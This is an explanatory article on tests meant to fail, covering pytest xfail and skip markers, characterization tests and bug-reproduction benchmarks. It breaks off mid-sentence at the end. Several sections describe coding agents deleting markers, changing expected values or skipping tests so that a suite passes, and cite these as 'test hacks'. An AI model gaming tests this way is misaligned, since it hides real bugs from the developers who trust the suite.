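# Tests that are meant to fail, and coding agents that treat them as defects

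## What a failing test can mean

An intended failure is an automated test failure that the people responsible for the code know about and want to keep for now. The test may record a bug nobody has had time to fix, or describe a feature nobody has written yet. A coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, can treat such a failure as a defect and try to fix it by deleting the note that marks the failure as expected, writing the missing feature early, or changing what the test checks.

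### Tests, runners and continuous integration

A test is a short piece of code that calls other code and checks the result with an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. The documentation for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing library, defines a test case as the smallest unit of testing, one that checks for a specific response to particular inputs. A test suite is a collection of test cases, and a test runner is the program that executes them and reports the outcome.

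Take a function that divides a restaurant bill, in cents, among several people:

```python
# bill.py
def split_bill(cents, people):
    share = cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder. `split_bill(100, 3)` should share out 100 cents without losing any, for instance as 34, 33 and 33. It returns `[33, 33, 33]`, which adds up to 99. One assertion is enough to expose the missing cent:

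```python
def test_plain():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100
```

pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, reports a failure by printing the asserted line and, beneath it, the values that the line produced. In the format that pytest's *How to write and report assertions in tests* sets out, the report on this test looks like this:

```
>       assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100
E       assert 99 == 100
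E        +  where 99 = sum([33, 33, 33])
E        +    where [33, 33, 33] = split_bill(100, 3)
```

Programmers call a suite "green" when its tests pass and "red" when any of them fails. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) traces the colours to JUnit, a testing library for Java that Kent Beck and Erich Gamma wrote in the 1990s, and to its relatives in other languages. These libraries often had a progress bar that turned from green to red when a test failed. Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of merging everyone's changes into the shared code at least daily and verifying each merge with an automated build and test run. Developers also call the automated run "CI", and many projects require it to succeed before a proposed change is merged.

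The norms around continuous integration (CI) are strict. Fowler writes that "99.9% green is still red", and he quotes Beck's rule that "nobody has a higher priority task than fixing the build". This is practitioners' advice, not a measurement, but it describes the habit most programmers learn, which is to treat red as a sign that something is broken and that somebody should deal with it now.

### Four causes of one printout

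The report on `test_plain` establishes that the sum was 99 and that the test required 100. It leaves open why.

When a test fails, most readers will suspect the code first. Fowler's *Self Testing Code* compares a test suite to a bug detector that goes off when someone on the team accidentally introduces a fault. The code is a sensible first guess when a test that passed yesterday fails after today's edit.

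The test can also be wrong. Perhaps the restaurant waives the odd cent, so 99 is the right total and whoever wrote 100 didn't know the rule. Language models make such mistakes when they write tests. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) groups 435 failing tests by cause. Language models had written the tests to reproduce reported bugs. Most failed because of poor test code or missing knowledge of the library under test. In one test for the mathematics library SymPy, the model didn't account for a method that could return `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The sample includes only failing tests, so it shows how such tests go wrong but gives little indication of how often.

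A test can also fail because its environment is broken. The machine that runs the tests might import an old installed copy of `bill.py`, so the cent would still be missing after someone had repaired the function in the repository. In the test runs for *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021), network problems kept Python's package installer from fetching some dependencies, and the tests then stopped with a `ModuleNotFoundError`. Practitioners interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) blamed unreliable failures on the tests, the product, the testing infrastructure and the hardware, including a bad batch of memory sticks.

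It can be hard to tell these causes apart. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) covers flaky end-to-end tests. End-to-end tests drive a whole application, and flaky ones pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code. Most of their failures could not be diagnosed from the test's source and the CI log alone. When a failure could be diagnosed, the decisive evidence came from the CI run, not the test's source.

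A test failure can also be intended. Rerunning the test does not help to identify an intended failure, because the test fails every time, as it would with an ordinary bug. Reading `split_bill` closely does not help either, because the function really is faulty. The difference is that people have decided when to repair the fault. A newcomer to the code, human or machine, can learn of that decision only if somebody recorded it in the test file, a bug tracker, the repository's standing instructions or the request itself.

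### How a coding agent meets a red test

Two well-known coding agents are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI works. The program sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run in the terminal. If it responds with a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

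The model receives a test report as text added to its prompt. The prompt includes only what the runner prints, unless the model opens the test file or reruns the tests with more detailed output.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example of what the agent might do when asked to "fix the failing tests": run the suite, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. The example includes no step for checking whether anyone wants a test to keep failing. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, a turn ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The agent can therefore leave a test failing and explain why, but whether it does so depends on how it interprets the failure.

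Agents have many chances to misread a failing test. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents under one rules file. Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher's parser could read their tool calls. Agents also edit test files often. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) compared commits (saved sets of changes) in public repositories and found that 23% of the agents' commits added or modified test files, against 13% of the others. Neither figure measures how often agents misread tests. The four-agent experiment did check for tampering and found no added skip markers in its 504 steps, but it did not check whether agents deleted markers that belonged there.

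### Five tests of one function

A team that knows about the missing cent and cannot repair it this week has a practical problem with `test_plain`. Code Maven's *Handling failing tests (bugs)*, a Python tutorial, puts it in everyday terms: if you add the failing test to the code, CI starts to fail and people start to ask questions, yet you don't want to hide the test either. The tutorial's answer is to mark the test as one that should fail. Other teams skip the test, or write down the present result as it is. Here are those three choices, followed by a test for a feature that does not exist yet:

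```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(reason="known bug: loses the remainder")
def test_marked():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100

@pytest.mark.skip(reason="known bug: loses the remainder")
def test_skipped():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100

def test_current():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 99

def test_tip():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 4, tip=20)) == 120
```

The lines that begin with `@` are markers, which control how the runner handles the test below them. With an expected-failure marker (`xfail`), pytest runs the test but doesn't count its failure against the suite. With a `skip` marker, pytest doesn't run the test. `test_tip` is a red-phase test, one that a developer writes before the code it checks. It is written for a future version of `split_bill` that accepts a tip in cents, and it splits the bill among four people so that the rounding bug doesn't affect the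 result. A real project would keep only one of the four tests of the missing cent.

With `test_plain` at the top of the file, a run of the whole suite prints roughly the following, leaving out the detailed reports on each failure:

```
test_bill.py Fxs.F                                                 [100%]

FAILED test_bill.py::test_plain - assert 99 == 100
FAILED test_bill.py::test_tip - TypeError: split_bill() got an unexpected...
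====== 2 failed, 1 passed, 1 skipped, 1 xfailed in 0.12s ======
```

The string `Fxs.F` gives one character per test, in order. `test_plain` gets an `F` for failed. `test_marked` also ran and failed over the same missing cent, but it gets a lower-case `x`, and pytest prints no error report for it. The `s` shows only that `test_skipped` did not run, and it would stay the same if someone repaired `split_bill`. `test_current` gets the dot for an ordinary pass, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from a test of correct behaviour. The last `F` is for `test_tip`, which stopped with a `TypeError` before reaching its comparison because the function has no parameter called `tip`.

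By default, according to pytest's documentation, the closing summary lists only failures and errors, so it omits the reasons that the team wrote into the markers. An agent that runs plain `pytest` sees the counts "1 skipped, 1 xfailed" but not the words "known bug". The option `-ra` adds a line with the reason for each skipped test and each expected failure. No option would help with `test_plain` and `test_tip`, because nobody has written down that their failure is intended.

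### Three errors, and when the same edit is right

Mistaken responses to these tests fall into three categories. Marker removal means deleting an expected-failure or skip marker while the reason for it still holds. Premature implementation means writing production code when the user asked only for a failing test, or writing more code than the current test requires. An altered assertion changes what a test checks, so that the test no longer records what its owners intended.

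| Test | Mistaken edit | Error | When the edit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_plain` | change 100 to 99 | altered assertion | the owners decide that a bill may lose the odd cent |
| `test_marked` | delete the `xfail` marker | marker removal | someone has repaired `split_bill` |
| `test_skipped` | delete the `skip` marker | marker removal | the reason for skipping has gone |
| `test_current` | change 99 to 100 | altered assertion | the same change repairs `split_bill` |
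| `test_tip` | write the tip option | premature implementation | the user has asked for the option |

Changing 100 to 99 makes a failing test pass but leaves the customers a cent short. *TDFlow* (2025), which describes a system in which language models write code to pass given tests, includes such changes in a table of "test hacks", along with skipping or disabling tests to get rid of a failure. Deleting the marker from `test_marked` or changing 99 to 100 in `test_current` makes a passing suite fail instead. An agent that runs the tests again then finds a failure it caused, and may try to fix it by changing the code.

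Much depends on what the user asked for. Suppose the request is to repair the lost cent. The agent can then rewrite the function so that the first few people pay one cent more:

```python
def split_bill(cents, people):
    share, rest = divmod(cents, people)
    return [share + 1] * rest + [share] * (people - rest)
```

For 100 cents and three people this gives `[34, 33, 33]`. `test_plain` now passes unchanged. Both markers are no longer needed and should be removed, and the 99 in `test_current` has to become 100, because otherwise the test would fail on a correct result. Three of the edits that the table lists as mistakes are now required. The tip option is still outside the request, so `test_tip` should keep failing.

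If the user instead asks for a test that demonstrates the bug, `test_plain` is the complete answer, and its failure is the evidence that it works. Rewriting the function as above would then be premature, even though the new code is correct.

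## Expected-failure and skip markers

Expected-failure and skip markers both keep the suite green, but a skipped test doesn't run. Each run therefore confirms that `test_marked` still fails but doesn't show whether `test_skipped` would now pass.

According to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests that cannot succeed*, a developer skips a test when the conditions it needs to pass are not met, such as when a Windows-only test runs on another system or a required database is unavailable. The `xfail` marker is for a test that the developer expects to fail, typically because of an unfixed bug or a missing feature. If a test marked `xfail` passes anyway, pytest reports an unexpected pass (xpass), which fails the suite if the marker is strict.

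The table gives pytest's result for one test of the missing cent and its verdict on the suite, assuming that every other test passes.

| Marker on the test | `split_bill` still faulty | `split_bill` repaired |
|---|---|---|
| none | failed; suite fails | passed; suite passes |
| `xfail` | xfailed; suite passes | xpassed; suite passes |
| `xfail(strict=True)` | xfailed; suite passes | failed; suite fails |
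| `skip` | skipped; suite passes | skipped; suite passes |

With a plain `xfail` marker, the suite passes whether or not the bug is still there. The only signs of a repair are a capital `X` in the progress line and "1 xpassed" in the closing count. In *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, Paul Ganssle, a maintainer of the Python date library dateutil, calls the plain marker little better than a "more resource-hungry version of skip", because most people won't notice a few unexpected passes in a run of hundreds or thousands of tests. This is one practitioner's judgement, and he gives no figures for it, but the table supports his reasoning. If the marker stays on after the repair and someone breaks `split_bill` again, the result changes from xpassed back to xfailed and the suite still passes.

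pytest's markers are not strict by default. Its reference text, in the version from *Merge pull request #11309 from bluetech/docs-xfail*, recommends the non-strict form for flaky tests and the strict form for tests that always fail, where developers want a clear signal if the test starts to pass. A new release of a library might have fixed the bug, for instance. A project can make every marker strict with one line in its configuration file, `xfail_strict = true`, which pytest also accepts as `strict_xfail = true`. In the full signature that O'Reilly's *Expecting Tests to Fail with pytest.mark.xfail* prints, the marker takes its strictness from that setting unless the developer gives a value. Someone who reads `@pytest.mark.xfail` in a test file therefore has to check the configuration as well to know what an unexpected pass will do.

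### From bug report to regression test

Ganssle was sceptical of expected-failure markers at first because storing broken tests in a repository felt to him like committing commented-out code. He changed his mind after J. Brock Mendel, another dateutil maintainer, suggested adding a marked test as part of a bug report. A good bug report already contains a small, self-contained example of what goes wrong, which is most of what a test needs.

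For the missing cent, that test is `test_marked`, now with a strict marker:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="known bug: loses the remainder")
def test_marked():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100
```

The strict marker is useful from the first run. If the test passes against the faulty code, the suite fails and the author learns that the test doesn't reproduce the bug.

The marker can then stay for days or years, and in the meantime the test is an acceptance criterion. Ganssle suggests telling new contributors that the bug is fixed when they can remove the marker and the suite still passes. A user who knows what the library should do can write the test without knowing how to fix the library, and someone else can fix it later.

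Eventually somebody repairs `split_bill`, perhaps on purpose and perhaps as a side effect of other work. The next run fails. In the output format that Ganssle (2022), in *xfail and skip*, shows on his slides, the report would be:

```
________________________ test_marked ________________________
[XPASS(strict)] known bug: loses the remainder
================== short test summary info ==================
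FAILED test_bill.py::test_marked
```

This report contains no failed assertion, because the assertion held. The code is right and the marker is out of date. Once a developer deletes the marker, `test_marked` becomes an ordinary regression test, which will fail if the bug comes back. Ganssle compares this to a ratchet, since nobody puts the marker back.

He has more than once seen maintainers close tickets because an unrelated change or an updated dependency had fixed the bug, though he doesn't claim that such accidental repairs are common. Without a test, a later change could bring the bug back and nobody would notice.

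It is right to remove an expected-failure marker when the test passes without it everywhere the marker applied, and for the reason the marker's author had in mind. A developer can check by running `pytest --runxfail`, which treats marked tests as if they had no marker. If `test_marked` still fails with `99 == 100`, the bug is still there and so is the reason for the marker. It is also fine to delete the marker before fixing the function, provided both edits are in the same change.

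Strictness also affects what a coding agent sees after a correct repair. With a plain marker, the suite passes, and the agent could finish its turn without removing the outdated marker. With a strict marker, the agent's correct edit causes a failure. The right response is to delete the marker, though undoing the repair or setting `strict=False` would also make the suite pass.

### pytest's options

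The `xfail` marker takes five optional arguments:

- `condition` limits the marker to certain circumstances, such as running on Windows. A marker with a condition also needs a reason.
- `reason` is a free text for human readers.
- `raises` names the type of error, or several types, that the failure must have. If the test stops with any other error, pytest reports an ordinary failure.
- `run=False` keeps pytest from running the test, though the result still counts as an expected failure. It suits tests that would crash the Python interpreter.
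- `strict=True` makes an unexpected pass fail the suite.

A condition on an `xfail` marker can mislead someone who runs the tests on only one machine. Suppose a test is marked `xfail` only on Windows because of a bug that appears only there. On Linux the condition is false, so pytest treats the test as ordinary and prints a dot when it passes. A developer or an agent working on Linux might think the marker is obsolete and delete it. The tests would still pass locally, but the Windows run in CI would fail.

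Developers can also call `pytest.xfail()` inside the test when they can't state the condition in advance. Despite its name, this call behaves much like a skip, because it raises an internal exception that stops the test immediately. Ganssle points out that a test stopped this way can never produce an unexpected pass and that the strict setting has no effect on it. He recommends the pytest-runtime-xfail plugin, which marks the test as expected to fail but lets it keep running.

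A lower-case `x` in pytest's progress line can mean that the test ran and failed, that pytest never started it because of `run=False`, or that the test stopped itself partway. The run confirms something about the bug only in the first case.

The `skip` marker skips a test unconditionally, while `skipif` takes a condition and a reason. If a test has several `skipif` markers, one true condition is enough to skip it. `pytest.skip()` skips a test from inside its body, and `pytest.importorskip()` skips tests when a library they need is missing. A developer can also skip a whole file by assigning a marker to the variable `pytestmark`, usually near the top, so someone who reads only a test in the middle of the file would see no marker on it.

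Markers can be narrower than a single test. pytest can run one test function on a list of inputs, and each input can have its own marker:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("cents, people", [
    (100, 4),
    pytest.param(100, 3, marks=pytest.mark.xfail(
        strict=True, reason="known bug: loses the remainder")),
])
def test_total(cents, people):
    assert sum(split_bill(cents, people)) == cents
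```

The bill for four people divides evenly, so that case passes and still tests the part of the function that works. Only the case with a remainder is an expected failure. Ganssle gives a counterexample using Hypothesis, a library that generates many inputs for one test. His test calls `pytest.xfail()` whenever the input is negative. pytest then reports a single expected failure for the whole test, which can hide real failures on positive inputs.

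### Failing for the wrong reason

An expected-failure marker confirms that a test fails, but not why. Ganssle illustrates this with a function that checks whether a number is a perfect square. The function takes the square root of its argument, so it raises a `ValueError` when the argument is negative. His marked test for this bug stores −4 in `v` but, because of a typo, calls the function on `w`, which is undefined. Python raises a `NameError` before it calls the function, and pytest records an expected failure, just as it would if the test had reached the bug.

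Now someone fixes the function so that it returns `False` for negative numbers. A strict marker should make the suite fail at this point, but the test still stops at the misspelt variable, so pytest records an expected failure and the suite passes. The misspelling is discovered only if the person who made the fix knows about the marker, removes it and runs the test again.

The `raises` option would have caught this. With `raises=ValueError`, a `NameError` counts as an ordinary failure, so the author would have seen it on the first run. Ganssle's slides show both results for a similar misspelling in a test that runs on three negative numbers. Without `raises`, pytest prints `xxx` and counts three expected failures. With it, pytest prints `FFF` and reports that the name is not defined.

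Ganssle still calls the option a very blunt instrument, because a failed assertion always raises the same type of error, `AssertionError`. Adding `raises=AssertionError` to `test_marked` would expose a misspelt variable or a call with the wrong number of arguments. It would not expose a test that required 1000 cents by mistake, or a further bug in `split_bill` that made everyone's share zero, because the assertion that the total is 100 fails whether the total is 99 or 0. A test that asserts the current faulty result, as `test_current` does, is more precise in this respect, because it fails on any other wrong total.

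### Markers in other frameworks

The `expectedFailure` marker in Python's own *unittest* library is strict. On Ganssle's slides, a run with one expected failure and one unexpected success ends in the word `FAILED`. The marker has no option to relax this, and it doesn't accept a reason, a condition or a type of error, so any explanation has to go in a comment. pytest can run *unittest* tests too, and it also reports their unexpected successes as failures. So in a project that uses both styles under pytest's default settings, when a bug disappears, a test with the *unittest* marker fails but one with pytest's own marker does not.

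Apple's equivalent for its XCTest framework is the function `XCTExpectFailure`. Apple's *Expected Failures* describes it as an option for teams that need every test to pass but can't fix a problem quickly. The developer states a reason in the call, and assertion failures after the call count as expected. If no assertion fails, the test fails, unless the developer has set `isStrict` to `false` to allow for a problem that comes and goes.

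Apple's function is also more precise than pytest's marker. A developer can wrap it around a few lines, so that a failure elsewhere in the test still counts as a real one. Its `issueMatcher` option accepts code that checks whether each failure is the expected one. This code can look for particular words in the failure's description, which would distinguish two failed assertions where pytest's `raises` could not. Apple notes that code coverage, the measure of how much of the code the tests execute, includes tests with expected failures, so a high figure can include code that the team knows to be faulty.

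In Jest, a JavaScript test runner, a test marked `test.failing` passes if its code throws an error and fails if it doesn't. Jest's `test.todo` holds only the title of a test that nobody has written yet, so there is nothing to run. Spock, a testing framework for Java and Groovy, has a `@PendingFeature` annotation for features under construction. Spock runs the annotated test and reports a failure as skipped. If the test passes, Spock fails it so that somebody removes the annotation.

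DejaGnu, a framework that several GNU projects use, has two kinds of expected failure. `KFAIL` marks a known bug in the program under test and includes a bug number, while `XFAIL` marks a fault in the surrounding environment, which the project's developers can't fix. A DejaGnu run ends with an error status after any unexpected result, including an unexpected pass. Of these frameworks, only pytest doesn't treat an unexpected pass as a failure by default.

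### One marker, several meanings

Ganssle recommends skipping a test that isn't supposed to work in the current environment, and marking a test `xfail` if it should work but currently doesn't. A skip should therefore nearly always have a condition. He considers an unconditionally skipped test dead code, because nobody runs it or intends to change the software to make it pass. He makes an exception for flaky tests when working out the exact conditions of the failure isn't worth the effort.

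Projects don't all follow this rule, so the marker alone explains less than it could. In *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies*, Dietrich, Rasheed and Tahir (2022) counted markers and related features in six Java programs with 8,234 tests in total. Their counts add up to 61 tests that developers had ignored or disabled unconditionally, 20 uses of assumptions and four conditional annotations. An assumption is a line in a JUnit test that states a condition the test needs, such as the machine having a screen, and JUnit skips the test if the condition doesn't hold. Unconditional skips clearly outnumber conditional ones in this sample, but it is small, and the researchers chose the programs because of known problems with flaky tests.

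The operating system NetBSD uses each marker for more than one purpose. Its expected failures include long-standing bugs and unimplemented features of published standards, and its skipped tests include flaky ones. *Empirical Derivations from an Evolving Test Suite* (Ruohonen and Tiwari, 2025) studies NetBSD's automated test runs from August 2011 to September 2025. In a run from around 23 January 2025, 10,226 tests passed, 608 were skipped and 89 failed. Developers had marked 87 of those failures as expected. The study covers only one project and does not trace how long the markers stayed or who removed them.

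Recommendations for marking flaky tests differ. NetBSD skips them, and Ganssle would too in awkward cases. pytest's reference recommends a non-strict `xfail` marker, and Apple recommends a non-strict expectation. A skip marker stops a test from running, whereas a test with a non-strict marker still runs but its outcome is ignored. Dietrich and colleagues built a tool, saflate, that skips tests without any marker in the code. When a test fails because of network trouble, saflate changes the result from failed to skipped so that the build can continue, and it records the likely cause. They describe a skip as an "unknown" state, which is apt because a skip doesn't show whether the code works.

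Unfinished work is another common reason for a marker. OpenWorm, an open-science project that aims to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans* in software, needs markers for this reason. As Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2015) explain in *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, if developers write the tests before the software, most tests fail at first, and a CI system that requires every test to pass would reject every early contribution. Expected-failure and skip markers let developers enable the tests one by one. Sarma and colleagues add that marked tests draw attention to missing functions, and that the share of passing tests measures progress.

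OpenWorm also tests whether each fact in its database about the worm is linked to a scientific paper. When developers expect new data, they often add these tests first and skip them until somebody has collected the facts from the literature. The tests then run and show whether the data are usable. By Ganssle's rule, these would be expected failures, since they should pass one day. With a skip, somebody has to remember to enable the tests. Sarma and colleagues report "extensive use" of both markers but don't give counts or mention how often tests stayed skipped for too long.

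What would justify removing a marker depends on which of these meanings it has:

| Why the marker is there | Markers in use | When removal is right |
|---|---|---|
| known bug | `xfail`, preferably strict | the test passes because someone has repaired the bug |
| unsupported platform | `skipif` | the project now supports the platform |
| unfinished feature or missing data | `xfail` or `skip` | the feature or the data have arrived |
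| flaky test | `skip` or non-strict `xfail` | someone has found and removed the cause |

A single passing run is good evidence for the first row, if the test fails for the right reason. It is very weak evidence for the last row, because a flaky test passes some of the time. A skip marker for an unsupported platform may be permanent, and an agent that removed it to "enable" the test would only cause a failure on that platform. The reason text, if there is any, might show which row applies, but the marker's name doesn't.

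### How long markers stay

Two 2021 studies of Java projects, with several researchers in common, show how human developers maintain such annotations. In *Studying Test Annotation Maintenance in the Wild*, Kim, Tsantalis and colleagues (2021) searched 82,810 commits in 12 open-source projects and found 23,936 changes to test annotations, 368 of which they classified by hand. They covered annotations of all kinds, including those that mark a method as a test. Annotation changes were more frequent than renaming or changing types, which are among the most ordinary edits programmers make. A reviewer therefore has no reason to be suspicious of an edit to a marker just because it is there.

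In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) tracked disabled tests through about 122,000 commits in 15 large Java systems, from January 2015 to January 2020. They counted a test as disabled if developers had added an `@Ignore` annotation, switched the test off with a setting, deleted the annotation that made it a test, or commented it out. Their tool found 3,111 such changes. They checked a sample of 584 changes by hand, some of which re-enabled or deleted tests, and the tool was right in 97% of cases.

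Of the 3,017 tests whose history Kim and colleagues could follow, developers had re-enabled 918 (30%) by the end of the period, deleted 848 (28%) and left 1,251 (41%) disabled. The median time was 39 days to re-enable a test and 92 days to delete one. The tests that remained disabled had been off for a median of 793 days. Kim and colleagues describe these as tests that developers never brought back, which is a little too strong, since someone may have re-enabled them after January 2020. But a test that has been off for more than two years has been disabled for much longer than developers usually take to re-enable one.

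To find out why developers disable tests, two of the researchers read the commit messages, comments and bug reports for a sample of 349 disabled tests. About 40% were disabled because they failed. In 81 cases developers had disabled a test while they worked on a bug, and in 42 the test was flaky. Just under a quarter were disabled because of work on features. In the data-processing system Flink, for example, a developer commented out some tests for retrieving log files and left a note to activate them once the new web interface could retrieve logs. Other tests needed manual set-up or took too long to run every time, and some were disabled until an outside library was fixed.

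Many of these tests stayed disabled after the reason for disabling them was gone. Of the 141 tests in the sample that were still disabled, Kim and colleagues found that only 10% had an issue that was still open. In 68% of cases the team had resolved the issue but left the test disabled, and the remaining 22% had no entry in the issue tracker. Developers re-enabled 30 of the 62 tests that they had disabled for new or improved features, but only seven of the 42 flaky ones. They also re-enabled seven of the 32 tests for which the researchers could find no explanation, sometimes just a commit message such as "Disable Test".

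The study covers skipping and cruder ways of disabling tests, so it can't show whether expected-failure markers fare any better. A strict marker should do better with repaired bugs, because it fails the suite on the first run after the repair, while a skipped test gives no signal. Neither study tested this. The figures do mean that some of the markers a coding agent finds in an old repository will be out of date. If the agent never removes a marker, those tests will stay disabled, but if it removes every marker, some intended failures will become build failures. For a skipped test, the agent can at least remove the marker temporarily, run the test, and look up any bug cited in the reason.

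## Tests that record a known bug

An expected-failure marker controls what the runner does with a failure, but whoever writes a test for a known bug must also decide whether it asserts the correct result or the current, wrong one. `test_marked` asserts the correct total, 100, and fails until somebody fixes `split_bill`, while `test_current` asserts 99, which the function returns now, and passes until then.

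### Characterization tests

A test such as `test_current` is a characterization test, which asserts what the code does now, whether or not that is right. According to *Characterization Tests*, on the programming blog DaedTech, Michael Feathers coined the term in his book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*. DaedTech gives the extreme example of a method that should add two numbers but returns 12 for 1 and 1. The programmer writes a test that expects 12 and moves on.

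The technique is for legacy code, which people have to change although it has too few tests to show what a change breaks. With such code, Feathers (2002) writes, no one "knows" whether it is correct. The expected values therefore come from the code itself. ploeh blog's *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) quotes his recipe, which in outline is:

1. Call the code from a test.
2. Write an assertion that you know will fail.
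3. Read the actual result in the failure report.
4. Change the assertion so that it expects that result.
5. Repeat.

For `split_bill`, a programmer might first assert that the total is 0. pytest reports `assert 99 == 0`, and the programmer replaces the 0 with 99. The failure in step 2 is also intended, though it lasts only a minute or so. The edit in step 4 would be a mistake in `test_plain`, because it changes the expected value to whatever the code returned.

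Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, describes a function that removes text between angle brackets. A test expects an empty string when the input is `<>`. He writes that whether this is a bug depends on the context, and he advises leaving the test in place if nobody has determined that it is one. A reader who finds 99 in a characterization test also needs context, because the team may know about the missing cent, may never have noticed it, or may want it.

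### What a later reader can learn

| | Test asserts 100 | Test asserts 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug still there | fails | passes |
| Bug repaired | passes | fails with `assert 100 == 99` |
| Bug gets worse (total 0) | fails, as before | fails |
| What the assertion leaves out | the present total | the correct total |
| Edit it invites | change 100 to 99 | change 99 to 100 |

A characterization test causes trouble in the second row. When someone repairs the function, the suite fails with a report that looks just like an ordinary regression, and an agent that trusts the test will undo the repair. A strict marker would at least have printed its reason, but `test_current` needs a descriptive name or a comment to explain the failure.

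Both edits in the last row take the expected value from the wrong source. The 100 comes from the requirement that a bill must add up, so the code's output is no reason to change it. The 99 records what the code currently outputs and should stay until the code changes, even though it doesn't meet the requirement.

If an agent changes the test's expected value from 100 to 99, the test will pass while the bug remains and fail once someone fixes it correctly.

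Human developers often change expected values for good reason. In *Back to the Future!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined a sample of 300 tests from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java programs. Developers had added or modified each test after a bug report, and in 58 of them they had changed the expected output to fit a change in the code. In the JSON library JacksonCore, a bug fix changed how the program calculates hash codes, so the developers raised a count in an existing test from 8524 to 8534. This edit was right because they had changed the code on purpose.

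### The fail-to-pass criterion

A test that asserts the correct result should fail because of the bug and for no other reason. Researchers check this by running the test twice, on the faulty code and on the repaired code. A bug-reproducing test fails the first time and passes the second. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, write this as exec(*s*, *R*) = F and exec(*s*, *R* ∘ *X*) = P, where *s* is the test, *R* the faulty code and *R* ∘ *X* the same code after the repair *X*. Four assertions about `split_bill` give the four possible combinations:

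| Assertion | Faulty code | Repaired code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100` | fails | passes | reproduces the bug |
| `sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 1000` | fails | fails | wrong expected value |
| `sum(split_bill(100, 4)) == 100` | passes | passes | does not touch the bug |
| `sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 99` | passes | fails | records the faulty result |

SWT-Bench, a benchmark for this task, contains 1,983 bug reports and other issues from 12 popular Python projects, each with the developers' repair. A language model or coding agent gets the report and the unrepaired code and has to write tests. It succeeds if at least one test goes from failing to passing when the repair is applied and none of its tests fails on the repaired code. By that rule, an agent that added `test_current` alongside `test_plain` would fail the task.

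Mündler and colleagues ran LIBRO, an older test generator, with GPT-4 on 276 of the issues. It produced a test that failed on the faulty code for 60.1% of them, but a test that also passed after the repair, as the criterion requires, for only 15.2%. A test can easily fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. *AssertFlip* (Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) lists syntax errors, missing imports, incomplete set-up, calls to functions that don't exist, and placeholders such as `assert False`. A user who asked for "a failing test" and checked only that it failed would accept any of these.

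Agents have improved a lot since then. *DPIAgent* (2026) reports a success rate of 81.76% with GPT-5 on SWT-Bench Verified, a set of 433 hand-checked issues. Its agent must write down its diagnosis of the bug before it starts on the test. Claude Code reached 72.51% with the same model. These experiments tested agents only on writing new tests, so they don't show whether an agent would leave alone such a test it came across later.

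In everyday work the repair doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check the second half of the criterion directly. *Execution-Feedback Driven Test Generation from SWE Issues* (2025) describes e-Otter++, a tool that has a language model write trial repairs and uses them as stand-ins for the real one. The trial repairs are often imperfect, but a test that passes on them is more likely to pass on the real repair. DPIAgent's researchers borrowed the idea. They generated six candidate tests and three trial repairs for each issue and chose the test that went from failing to passing on the most repairs, which raised the success rate to 86.17%.

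Trying several repairs also helps catch tests that are too narrow. A test that requires exactly `[34, 33, 33]` meets the criterion for the repair shown earlier, but it would fail on an equally good repair that charges the extra cent to the last person. When a user asks only for a test, a coding agent can use the same method by writing a trial repair, running the test, and undoing the repair. Leaving the repair in place would be a premature implementation.

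### Writing the passing test first

Khatib and colleagues built AssertFlip, a tool that turns a passing test that records a bug into a failing one. The model reads the bug report and the suspect code, plans a test, and writes one that passes on the faulty code by asserting the faulty result. If the test doesn't run or doesn't pass, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to ten times. Once the test passes, the model inverts the assertions, changing as little else as possible. For the missing cent, it would first write a test that expects 99 and then change the 99 to 100. The tool then uses a separate prompt to have the model check whether the new failure comes from the reported bug. If the model's answer is no, the tool starts over with a new plan.

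Requiring the first version of the test to pass rules out many accidental failures. A test with a misspelt variable or a missing import cannot pass, so the tool never inverts it. On SWT-Bench Verified with GPT-4o, AssertFlip succeeded on 189 of 433 issues (43.6%). When Khatib and colleagues kept the rest of the process but told the model to write a failing test directly, it succeeded on 105 (24.2%). AssertFlip submitted no test for 107 issues rather than submit a doubtful one, so 58% of the tests it did submit were right.

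The comparison is fair, but it covers only one model, from 2024. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* compares AssertFlip with OpenHands, a general coding agent that writes the failing test directly, on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Of the 994 tests the two tools generated, 435 failed the benchmark's evaluation. With GPT-5-mini, 17% of AssertFlip's tests failed the evaluation, compared with 39% of OpenHands's. But OpenHands wrote many more tests, and subtracting these failures leaves it with 282 successful tests to AssertFlip's 218. Starting with a passing test, as AssertFlip does, makes each test more reliable, but it may not reproduce more bugs with a stronger model.

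*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* also shows what the method leaves unsolved. Adding up its counts for both models gives:

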